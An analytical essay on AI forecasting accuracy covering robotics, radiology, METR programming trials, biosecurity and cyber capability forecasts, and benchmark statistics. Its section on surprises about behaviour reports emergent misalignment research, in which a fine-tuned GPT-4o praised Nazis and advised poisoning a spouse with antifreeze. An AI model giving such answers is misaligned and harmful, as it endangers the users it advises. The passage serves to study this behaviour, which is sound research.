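Forecasters have recently paid more attention to robots, but LEAP's round of robotics questions came shortly before its spring 2026 survey, so most of the answers can't be scored yet. The panel's better-known forecast, a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, doesn't cover robots, because the Forecasting Research Institute defined it by performance in "primarily non-physical" occupations. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a professional forecaster describes humanoids as experimental because of their cost, speed and poor dexterity. Another points out that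 replacing seven million workers would require building many robots, which takes time even if the robots work.

### Radiologists

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

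Those ten years have now passed, and hospitals want more radiologists. US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress*. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had over 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than in 2016, according to *The New York Times*. A doctor who took Hinton's advice in 2017 would have missed the chance to qualify a few years later in a profession short of staff.

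Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He has a point about what AI can do. American regulators have cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology, and some match specialists at spotting particular problems. But most of these products look for one or a few conditions in one type of scan, and their accuracy can drop at a hospital whose machines or patients differ from those in the training data.

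Even perfect image analysis would not have justified his advice. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. Rules on who may sign a diagnosis, and on who pays if it is wrong, give hospitals another reason to keep a person involved. If AI makes each scan quicker to read, doctors may order more scans, which could increase the demand for radiologists.

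Hinton's remark combined a forecast about a task with a forecast about a profession. He was too optimistic about the task by at least a few years. His forecast about the profession was much further off, because he gave little weight to the rest of radiologists' work.

### The METR productivity trial

METR, the nonprofit that measures AI's time horizons, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 of how much AI speeds up programmers. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

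| Who | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Tasks took about 57% longer than the developers had forecast (1.19 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.57) and nearly twice as long as the outside experts had forecast. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time, which casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

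The margin of error was wide, from about 2% to 39% slower, but a time saving of 24% was still very unlikely for this group. The setting also made it hard for AI to help. The developers knew their code so well that they needed little help, and their projects had strict and often unwritten standards. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and correcting the rest. A beginner on a small new project might have had a very different result.

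METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, and reported in February 2026 that the slowdown had probably gone. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference.

METR thought the true gains were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some did not take part and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. The people and tasks left in the sample benefited less than usual, and METR decided to redesign the experiment. The original forecasts of a 24% gain may have been only a year or so early, at least for some developers.

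### Which surprises concern ability, reliability or adoption

| Forecast | Ability | Reliability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | On freeways by 2012 | Good enough for paying passengers in some areas, with remote help | 14 cities and growing fast, but a small share of all trips |
| Folding laundry | Shown for many kinds of clothing | High for towels, too low for mixed clothing | Some commercial laundries |
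| Cooking and furniture assembly | Parts of the task only | Little evidence | Almost none |
| Replacing radiologists | Some image-reading tasks | Varies between hospitals | AI is common as an aid, but hospitals still hire |
| Faster programming | Considerable by 2025 | Many unusable suggestions in METR's first trial | Very wide |

Driverless taxis were late mainly because of reliability. Cars could drive themselves in good conditions years before anyone could trust them with no one at the wheel, and executives in 2016 seem to have assumed that the remaining work would be quick. Household robots may now be at a similar stage for laundry and tidying. They still can't cook or assemble furniture, so forecasters can't yet use the history of self-driving cars to estimate how long those tasks will take.

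Radiology is the clearest case of a forecast that failed because adoption was slow, although shortcomings in ability and reliability also contributed. METR's first result is harder to classify. Developers had adopted the tools, and the tools could write a good deal of code, but checking unreliable output seems to have taken more time than the good output saved.

The revenue of the leading AI companies has beaten nearly every forecast, so adoption isn't always slow. Anyone with a browser can start using a language model the same day, while a taxi service has to buy cars, build depots and get permits, and a hospital has to satisfy regulators and insurers. However, revenue measures what people will pay for AI rather than how productive it makes them, and the developers in METR's first trial would presumably have paid for tools that were slowing them down.

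## Dangerous abilities and unexpected behaviour

Safety measures are most urgent for the abilities that could do the most harm, such as helping someone make a dangerous virus or break into computer systems. AI has mostly reached high scores on tests of these abilities sooner than forecasters expected. But in a 2025 laboratory trial, AI helped beginners less than forecasters expected, a result that looks more like the record on radiology than the one on mathematics.

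### The virology test

The main forecast for biology comes from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

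In one of the survey's scenarios, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, and 57 virologists helped develop it. Most participants expected AI to match the team only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

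That makes the typical forecast at least five years too late. Models may already have been close to this ability when the participants answered, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models first matched its experts in 2024 on open-ended biology and chemistry questions.

The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. Together, these figures limit how likely the experts can have thought a match was:

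0.3% = P(match) × 1.5% + P(no match) × risk without a match

Even if the risk without a match were zero, the chance of a match would be at most 20%, so the result was a surprise of at least 2.3 bits. This figure is rough because medians from separate questions aren't necessarily consistent with each other.

Taken literally, the study implies that experts should now put the risk at about 1.5%. But in a survey run after o3 passed the test, 77 forecasters again gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, using a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. They were a different group, and some may not have known about o3. Still, the result seems to have worried people less than the first group's answers implied.

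The first group also thought safeguards would help a lot. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### A trial with beginners

Answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping someone do it. In mid-2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus, with very little instruction. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to also use AI models, some of which lacked their biological safeguards. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17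 virologists predicted before the results were known.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't show whether AI helped slightly or not at all. But it is strong evidence against the forecasts. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes among about 77 people would have been 0.4%.

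The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but much of their error had nothing to do with AI. They expected 30% of beginners to succeed with just the internet, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn.

AI models from the same year therefore beat forecasts on a virology test but fell short of them in a laboratory. The physical work may explain much of the gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported in 2026 that AI enabled people with limited training to perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done on a computer. After seeing the laboratory trial's results, forecasters expected only slow improvement, with a success rate of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

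A similar result for hacking didn't last long. The research organisation RAND had found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks, and that people almost never completed the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that by April 2026, AI agents had made hacking much more accessible to people without special expertise. The same may not happen with laboratory work, because an agent can hack by itself but needs a robot to handle cells.

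### Hacking forecasts and results

The most detailed dated forecast of AI hacking is by Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*. Dean expected the best AI to score 80% on Cybench by December 2025 and 100% a year later. The best score at the end of 2025 was 82%, well above the AI 2025 survey's median forecast. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had come close to the maximum, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Dean's forecast was accurate for 2025 and probably a few months too late for 2026. The comparison is rough, because Dean allowed ten attempts at each problem but limited the cost.

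Dean also forecast the length of hacking tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a team of five experts would need. The forecast was 50 minutes for the end of 2025 and five hours for the end of 2026, which means doubling about every 4.6 months.

AISI tracks a similar quantity, but for one expert and an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had changed this to 4.7 months, almost exactly the pace Dean had forecast for the year. The difference matters because, for a doubling time of d months:

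growth in a year = 2^(12/d)

A doubling time of eight months means growth of 2.8 times a year, and one of 4.7 months means 5.9 times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, which take an expert eight to 12 hours, so these tasks are too easy to measure its limit. AISI says its curve is not a prediction, so beating it doesn't count as an expert surprise, but someone who had forecast by extending the trend would have underestimated progress.

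The size of the jump depends on the skill. Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. It combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend, so Mythos Preview doesn't look like a one-off.

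The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of credits for using Mythos Preview to search for them, and more searching could explain much of the increase. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found only one minor flaw.

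Earlier models had also improved quickly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that reports of AI finding flaws involved single- or double-digit numbers through most of 2025, while Claude Opus 4.6 found over 500 after its release in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes AI's ability to find flaws as "on trend" in *The AI Security Landscape*.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. But Dean's forecasts don't cover cryptography, so this result doesn't count as a missed forecast.

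Most of the scored forecasts of dangerous abilities were too low, including the 30% chance AI 2025 respondents gave that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks, if Epoch AI's disputed verdict is right. But there are only a handful of these forecasts, far fewer than for mathematics, so one more laboratory trial could change the conclusion about biology.

### Surprises about behaviour

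An AI system's abilities are what it can do, and its behaviour is what it does when people use it. Language models have long been able to write that AIs should rule the world when asked to play a villain. It is much stranger for a model to give this opinion when asked for its philosophical thoughts.

Forecasts of behaviour also usually concern what will happen if developers train a model in a certain way, rather than when something will happen. Even a very unlikely result can't be early or late, so it doesn't belong in a tally of early and late surprises.

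The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws but never mentioned them.

The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it did so 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. It praised the Nazis and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. But it refused to give a recipe for napalm, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards.

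Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, described the team's checks in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The effect disappeared when the code was secure, and mostly disappeared when the user had asked for flawed code for a security class. The cause seems to be that the answers could harm an unsuspecting user. Evans thinks the model learned to play a generally malicious character.

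### Did anyone expect it?

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of plausible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to the team's summary, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

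*On Emergent Misalignment* recounts that Evans soon used the survey to answer people on Twitter who said the result was obvious. He replied that researchers who hadn't seen the result did not expect it. In 2026 he also said that he knew of no earlier theory that predicted it. But he called the survey "little", and its ratings of surprise are not probabilities, so nobody can convert them into bits.

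A more serious objection is that researchers publish strange behaviour because it is strange. Suppose they run 1,000 training experiments, are 99% sure of the outcome of each, and are perfectly calibrated. They will still be wrong about roughly ten experiments, each with a surprise of 6.6 bits. If they publish only those ten, readers will conclude that nobody understands how training affects behaviour, even though the researchers predicted about 990 outcomes correctly.

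Registering predictions in advance can solve this problem, but the emergent misalignment survey solves only part of it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* calls it a pre-registered survey that experts failed. The team hid the real results in a list, so respondents couldn't claim afterwards that they had known all along. But the team ran the survey after getting its startling result, so the survey can't show how often experts misjudge training experiments in general.

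To measure that, researchers would have to collect predictions before anyone knows the outcome and publish the outcome whatever it is. In 2025, Active Site's laboratory trial and METR's first trial with programmers came close to this. In both, forecasters expected AI to be more helpful than it was. But they measured how useful AI is to people, so they provide little evidence about whether experts can predict its behaviour.

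Later research has made emergent misalignment look less mysterious. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar each test question was to the harmful training data. After training, models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to that data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and training data. Changing the format of the training data, for example from advice to code, cut the rate of harmful answers by about half on average.

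This helps people who already know about the effect predict which questions will produce harmful answers. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the effect itself before 2025, since Li and colleagues knew what to look for.

The behaviour is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate depends on who or what judges the answers, where the judge draws the line and which questions researchers choose. The gap between 20% and 5.9% for the same model is an example. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because the training answers differed in length. The quick cure disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths. A forecaster could correctly predict such a cure but be wrong about its cause.

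There is even less evidence on unexpected behaviour than on dangerous abilities. *Training model to predict its own generalization* describes an attempt to train models to forecast the effects of their own training. The method showed some promise on emergent misalignment, which the researchers now class among the "less surprising" effects. They had not tested it on effects that are hard to predict, because they had too few examples that smaller models could reproduce.

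## Whether the pattern is real and what could explain it

Surprises about behaviour have no due date, but most other missed forecasts do, and they seem to follow a pattern. The claim that they cluster has three premises:

1. Early surprises concentrate in language and in digital tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.
2. Late surprises concentrate in physical work, in reliability and in adoption.
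3. Both of these hold for forecasts in general, and not only for the famous ones.

Someone could accept the first two premises for the well-known cases and still doubt the third, since olympiad gold and driverless cars are well known partly because forecasters got them wrong. Testing the third premise requires a list of forecasts compiled before anyone knew which would fail. The 2016 survey of AI researchers provides one of the few such lists that cover both language and physical work.

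### Counting the 2016 milestones

Respondents' dates clearly missed for nine of the 17 milestones compared with events at the ten-year mark. AI met the poker and history essay milestones on time. The other six had dates of 2026 or later, and AI had not met them when Asterisk checked in June 2023.

| Kind of task | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Language, mathematics and code | Speech transcription, open-ended questions, Putnam contest, publishable theorems, Python | Sorting lists |
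| Games and physical work | None | StarCraft 2, Angry Birds, laundry |

StarCraft 2 and Angry Birds count as late whatever has happened since 2023, because AI had already missed both dates by then.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the kind of task made no difference. Four of the nine milestones were late, and there are C(9,4) = 126 ways to choose which four. For all three games and physical tasks to be late, the fourth late milestone must be one of the other six, which can happen in six ways:

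p = 6 ÷ 126 ≈ 0.048

The same method works on the full list of 32 milestones as it stood in June 2023. Language and code then had five early milestones and three late ones, while games and physical work had none early and four late. There are C(12,5) = 792 ways to choose which five of the 12 were early, and in C(8,5) = 56 of them all five fall in language and code:

p = 56 ÷ 792 ≈ 0.071

Both figures are one-sided, meaning they count only splits in the direction of the claim. The two counts share seven milestones, so the second adds little evidence.

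The grouping is a bigger problem than the sample size. Games are digital and a program can score them, so by the first premise they should have been early. Grouping them with laundry counts evidence against the claim as evidence for it. If games are grouped with the other digital tasks, the 2026 count becomes five early and three late digital milestones, and one late physical milestone. Four of the nine milestones were late, so if lateness were unrelated to the kind of task, the chance that the one physical milestone would be late is 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44.

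The survey supports the narrower claim that AI beat forecasts more often for language, mathematics and code than for games. It barely tests the contrast between digital and physical work. Levermore had also noticed that games and robotics lagged in these same results, so the grouping isn't independent of the data.

### Several milestones, one system

Fisher's test treats each milestone as a separate piece of evidence, but Asterisk credits a single system, ChatGPT, with meeting five of them. Judging by the dates, these were three question-answering tasks, explaining a program's moves in a game, and sorting lists. ChatGPT met all five at about the same time, but three count as early because respondents had predicted 2026 for them, and two count as late because respondents had predicted 2021.

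Merging milestones that probably share a cause weakens the result, and so does dropping the disputed verdicts on transcription and theorems.

| Count | Language, mathematics and code | Games and physical work | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 early, 1 late | 0 early, 3 late | 0.048 |
| 2026, without disputed verdicts | 3 early, 1 late | 0 early, 3 late | 0.114 |
| 2026, with mathematics as one result and games as one | 4 early, 1 late | 0 early, 2 late | 0.143 |
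| 2023 | 5 early, 3 late | 0 early, 4 late | 0.071 |
| 2023, with ChatGPT as one early result | 3 early, 1 late | 0 early, 4 late | 0.071 |
| 2023, with games also as one result | 3 early, 1 late | 0 early, 2 late | 0.200 |

A standard formula shows how quickly correlation uses up evidence. If n results have an average correlation of r with one another, they are worth about this many independent ones:

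effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between language model benchmarks. At those values, five results provide about as much evidence as 1.5 and 1.3 independent ones, respectively. Forecasters' errors may be less closely correlated than models' scores, but five early language milestones are still clearly much weaker evidence than they look.

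### Other ways the record could mislead

The most obvious concern is that the pattern reflects news coverage, since a collection of famous misses depends on what journalists chose to report. Researchers can address this by using questions set in advance. Across the 69 Metaculus questions, Prieto found that forecasters had been more pessimistic about benchmarks than about computing, research papers or economic indicators. Each difference was statistically significant in a regression (p < 0.01).

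That is decent evidence for early surprises beyond the famous cases. Prieto also looked at the ten largest misses and found no obvious common cause. These forecasts don't help with late surprises, because they are about things like supercomputers and paper counts, from which we can learn little about robots. The executives' failed predictions about driverless cars don't help either, since Brooks had collected them to illustrate hype.

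Hindsight also distorts the record. Before Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of possible outcomes. They later asked the same people to recall their estimates. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened. Experts who now say they expected AI to master mathematics may be making the same mistake.

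With written forecasts, we don't have to rely on experts' memories of what they expected, but people can still choose categories and explanations after seeing the results. Most explanations for the pattern have this weakness.

Unmet milestones also bias the count, because the Putnam contest and the publishable theorems were forecast for dates so distant that they could so far only have arrived early. Adding up the probabilities respondents gave for each milestone being met by mid-2026 avoids this bias, since the total is the number of milestones they should have expected by then.

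For the eight milestones in language, mathematics and code, the sum is 2.5. AI has met five, or seven counting the disputed ones. If the milestones were independent, the chance of meeting five or more would be about 3.5%.

For the seven milestones in games and physical work, the sum is 4.0. AI has met the poker milestone and, if the half-marathon robot's pace counts, the 5 km run. It has not met the laundry milestone, and the other four (StarCraft, Angry Birds, LEGO and the ten-minute game) were last assessed in June 2023. If all four are still unmet, the total is two, and the chance of two or fewer was about 10%. If AI has since met all four, the total is six, and forecasters were too pessimistic about both groups. Rechecking these four would take an afternoon and be more useful than another statistical test.

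Vague grading matters more because it affects some kinds of task more than others. A grader has to decide what counts as a "good" answer to a question with no settled answer, or as an adequate explanation of a move in a game, and a generous grader will judge that both milestones were met early. The laundry milestone, by contrast, specifies the speed and quality of a clothing-store employee. Removing those two language milestones and transcription from the 2023 count leaves two early and three late in one group, against none early and four late in the other, and p rises to 0.28.

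Benchmarks add another bias because their makers usually choose problems that current models fail. Sometimes models fail because the task is hard for them, and sometimes because no lab has tried to train them for it. In the second case, scores can jump as soon as a lab tries. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also suggests that people may create benchmarks in areas where they expect progress within months.

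Forecasters know how benchmarks are made, but they may not adjust for it enough. Holson's challenges for household robots also looked hard, and robots completed most of them much sooner than he expected. So the apparent contrast between digital and physical work may partly reflect a difference between chosen tests and everyday use.

AI's faster-than-expected progress on mathematics and language benchmarks looks real, because it recurs across several sets of forecasts that people wrote down in advance. Slower-than-expected progress in physical work is plausible, but the evidence is mostly one survey milestone and a collection of executives' promises. Adoption doesn't fit the pattern of slower-than-expected progress well, since revenue beat almost every forecast.

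### What an explanation has to explain

Forecasters who know that robots learn slowly will predict late dates for robotics milestones and won't be surprised when progress is slow. An explanation of surprises therefore has to cover both why progress differs between tasks and why forecasters failed to allow for that difference. Most of the usual explanations cover only one of the two. They also imply different forecasting errors, except for the arrival of a strong newcomer, which could happen in any field.

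| Explanation | Early surprises expected in | Late surprises expected in |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters judge difficulty by human effort | Work that few people can do | Everyday movement and perception |
| Cheap automatic feedback speeds up training | Tasks a program can mark | Tasks only people or the physical world can mark |
| Text is abundant and robot data is scarce | Language | Robots |
| One general ability lies behind many benchmarks | Most text-based tests at once | Nothing in particular |
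| Forecasters read logarithmic progress as linear | Tests with low scores so far | Tests with high scores so far |
| Forecasters expect fast trends to slow | Anything that keeps up its recent pace | Anything that falls back to its old pace |

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that reasoning only seems hard because people are bad at it, since abstract thought was "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, while evolution had been improving the senses and muscles for a billion years.

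*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) adds a reason forecasters would get this wrong. People judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. Mathematics looks hard because a few mathematicians are far better than the rest, and folding a shirt looks easy because almost everyone can do it. But a small gap between people may just mean evolution has already optimised the skill in everyone.

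Erdil thinks evolution probably improved the way the brain learns, rather than encoding these skills in it directly. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data, far too little to specify some 100 trillion connections between brain cells. Evolution also had much longer to improve how the brain learns movement than how it learns algebra.

This idea fits the 2016 forecasts well. Forecasters expected the longest waits for publishable theorems, the Putnam contest and a bestselling novel, all of which are beyond most people. Few of the idea's supporters had used it to make predictions in advance, but Erdil did in December 2024. He expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, and art that needs no physical skill before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He gave no dates, but he placed mathematics among the first work to be automated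 when the surveyed researchers still thought AI was about 30 years from solving a famous open problem.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it mostly reflects which tasks researchers find interesting. In a hypothetical set of 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, human difficulty doesn't predict AI difficulty. But nobody discusses tasks that are easy for both, like noughts and crosses, and few people work on tasks that are hard for both, like predicting share prices. If those 200 tasks are left out, every remaining task is hard for one and easy for the other, as the paradox predicts. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* also attributes the paradox to people relying on the examples that come most easily to mind.

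That objection is strong if the paradox is meant as a law about all tasks. It is weaker here because forecasters also choose the interesting tasks. If the paradox holds among those tasks, it can still explain errors in forecasts about them.

It also has counterexamples. Recognising objects was a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012. Understanding speech is an everyday skill too, yet AI matched people at transcription early, if one accepts that verdict. StarCraft is the opposite case, since people did not evolve to play it and the best players are far better than average, so AI should have mastered it early but did not.

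The effort a task takes people is still some guide to how hard it is for AI. METR found that programming-contest problems that take people longer are also harder for AI. The link was weak for video, where models did nearly as well on long clips as on short ones, and the price of a freelance coding job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it. Human effort therefore works best for comparing tasks of the same kind, but a survey that covers both laundry and theorems requires comparisons across different kinds.

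### Cheap feedback

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that a task is easier to train AI on the easier it is to check. He lists five conditions:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the check tracks real quality closely
- solutions can be ranked, instead of only passing or failing.

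Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes much the same argument in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He calls verifiability the most predictive feature of a task because it determines how much an AI can practise. To practise, the AI must be able to start again, make many attempts and get a reward for good ones.

Hypothetically, if checking a mathematical answer takes one second, 10,000 computers can check 864 million answers a day. If folding a shirt takes two minutes, 100 robots working without a break can fold 72,000 shirts a day, which is 12,000 times fewer. Someone also has to unfold the shirts before the robots can practice on them again. Wei thinks this difference in the speed of practice is why AI has progressed so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

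Wei's account implies that the evidence from benchmarks is partly circular. He notes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that a benchmark that failed them would struggle to become popular. AI's repeated success on popular benchmarks therefore can't show that it does worse on uncheckable tasks, because those benchmarks include hardly any.

Angry Birds is the obvious counterexample to Wei's law. It meets all five conditions, restarts instantly and gives a numerical score, yet AI reached the milestone later than the survey forecast. The law could still hold if no well-resourced lab tried hard, but then the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong either. That explanation is less plausible for StarCraft 2, because DeepMind did work on it. The StarCraft 2 milestone required the program to play from video of the screen, which may have added a perception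 problem that the final score does little to help solve.

By contrast, checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, as Wei himself notes. AI still wrote good school essays by 2023, either exactly when experts had forecast or earlier, depending on the wording of the survey question. It could also answer questions that have no settled answer four years earlier than forecast, though no program can mark those answers.

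SWE-bench Verified meets most of the conditions, since a program can test each software repair, yet the AI 2025 respondents overestimated the score. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, some of them had reasoned much as Wei does, arguing that the tasks suited models trained to reason and that labs were working specifically to raise their scores. Similarly, the people with the highest forecasts for RE-Bench (1.2 or more, compared with a result of 1.13) tended to cite fast feedback.

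These forecasters were right that easily obtained feedback speeds up progress, but their estimates slightly overstated its effect. Such feedback leads to earlier progress than forecast only while forecasters underrate it. If they no longer do, progress on checkable tasks could start to come later than forecast, without any change in how AI learns.

### Text and robot data

Language models' initial training helps explain the essays. The models learn to predict the next word, and a program can automatically check each prediction against the word that actually follows. This task meets most of Wei's conditions, with internet text supplying the correct answers. The check measures how well a model imitates text rather than whether an argument is sound, but imitating millions of competent essays is enough to produce a school essay.

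Robots have no comparable archive of recorded movements, so developers have to collect much of the data themselves. Erdil similarly expects AI to do well where it can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, even if the brain learns more from each example.

Data alone can't explain the slow progress in driving, though. Carmakers can record enormous amounts of it, yet METR found that Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly than language models. Data also can't explain Angry Birds, since a program can generate unlimited games to learn from. In mathematics, Erdil named a lack of abundant, high-quality data as the only obstacle to automating the abstract work, and suggested that developers could pay people to write more or generate it artificially. Artificial data is much more useful when answers can be checked, because a program can discard the mistakes.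 This makes the data and feedback explanations hard to separate in mathematics.

### One ability behind many benchmarks

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Researchers measure this with principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. With K benchmarks, the share it captures is:

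share = λ₁ ÷ K

Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of correlations between benchmarks. It equals K if all the benchmarks rank models identically, and 1 if they are uncorrelated.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the largest eigenvalue (λ₁) was 9.53, which accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and took this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, a forecaster who underestimates general progress will be surprised by language, mathematics and code in the same year, and the apparent cluster of surprises will be the result of that single error.

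The general factor may be splitting into separate factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so the fall may be noise. Krakauer also warns that comparing models from different years inflates the correlations between benchmarks, because newer models do better than older ones on all of them.

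*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a single number predicts benchmark scores well, but it also mentions an analysis with a second component. Models that score high on the second component are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

If forecasters were misjudging only general AI progress, their errors should all be in the same direction. But the AI 2025 respondents' forecasts for the same year were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on OSWorld and Cybench, so general progress can't be the whole explanation. It also can't explain robotics milestones that arrived later than expected, which none of these analyses appear to include.

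### Misreading the trend

Todd blamed two habits for forecasts that were too slow, and neither depends on the kind of task. One was treating progress on a logarithmic scale as if it were linear. For example, a forecaster might extend the first year's gain in a benchmark score in a straight line when the score is improving by 1 in log-odds every year.

| Starting score | After one year | Actual score later | Straight-line forecast |
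|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | 52.7% after four years | 15.0% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 94.5% after two years | 102.8% |

The same mistake makes forecasts too low when scores start near zero and too high when they start near the top. The AI 2025 survey fits this pattern well. Respondents' forecasts were too low on OSWorld and Cybench, where they saw starting scores of 24.5% and 35%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where they saw 55% or 71.7%.

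Three benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, and some respondents did reason about the whole curve. Epoch AI reports that several expected SWE-bench scores to climb quickly to about 90% because benchmark scores usually do once they reach the steep part. But if the explanation is right, the direction of the error should depend on how far scores have already risen, whatever the test is about.

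Todd's other mistake was expecting fast progress to slow down, which led him to forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one. METR's figures for software tasks show how far off such a forecast can be. The length of tasks that models could complete had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

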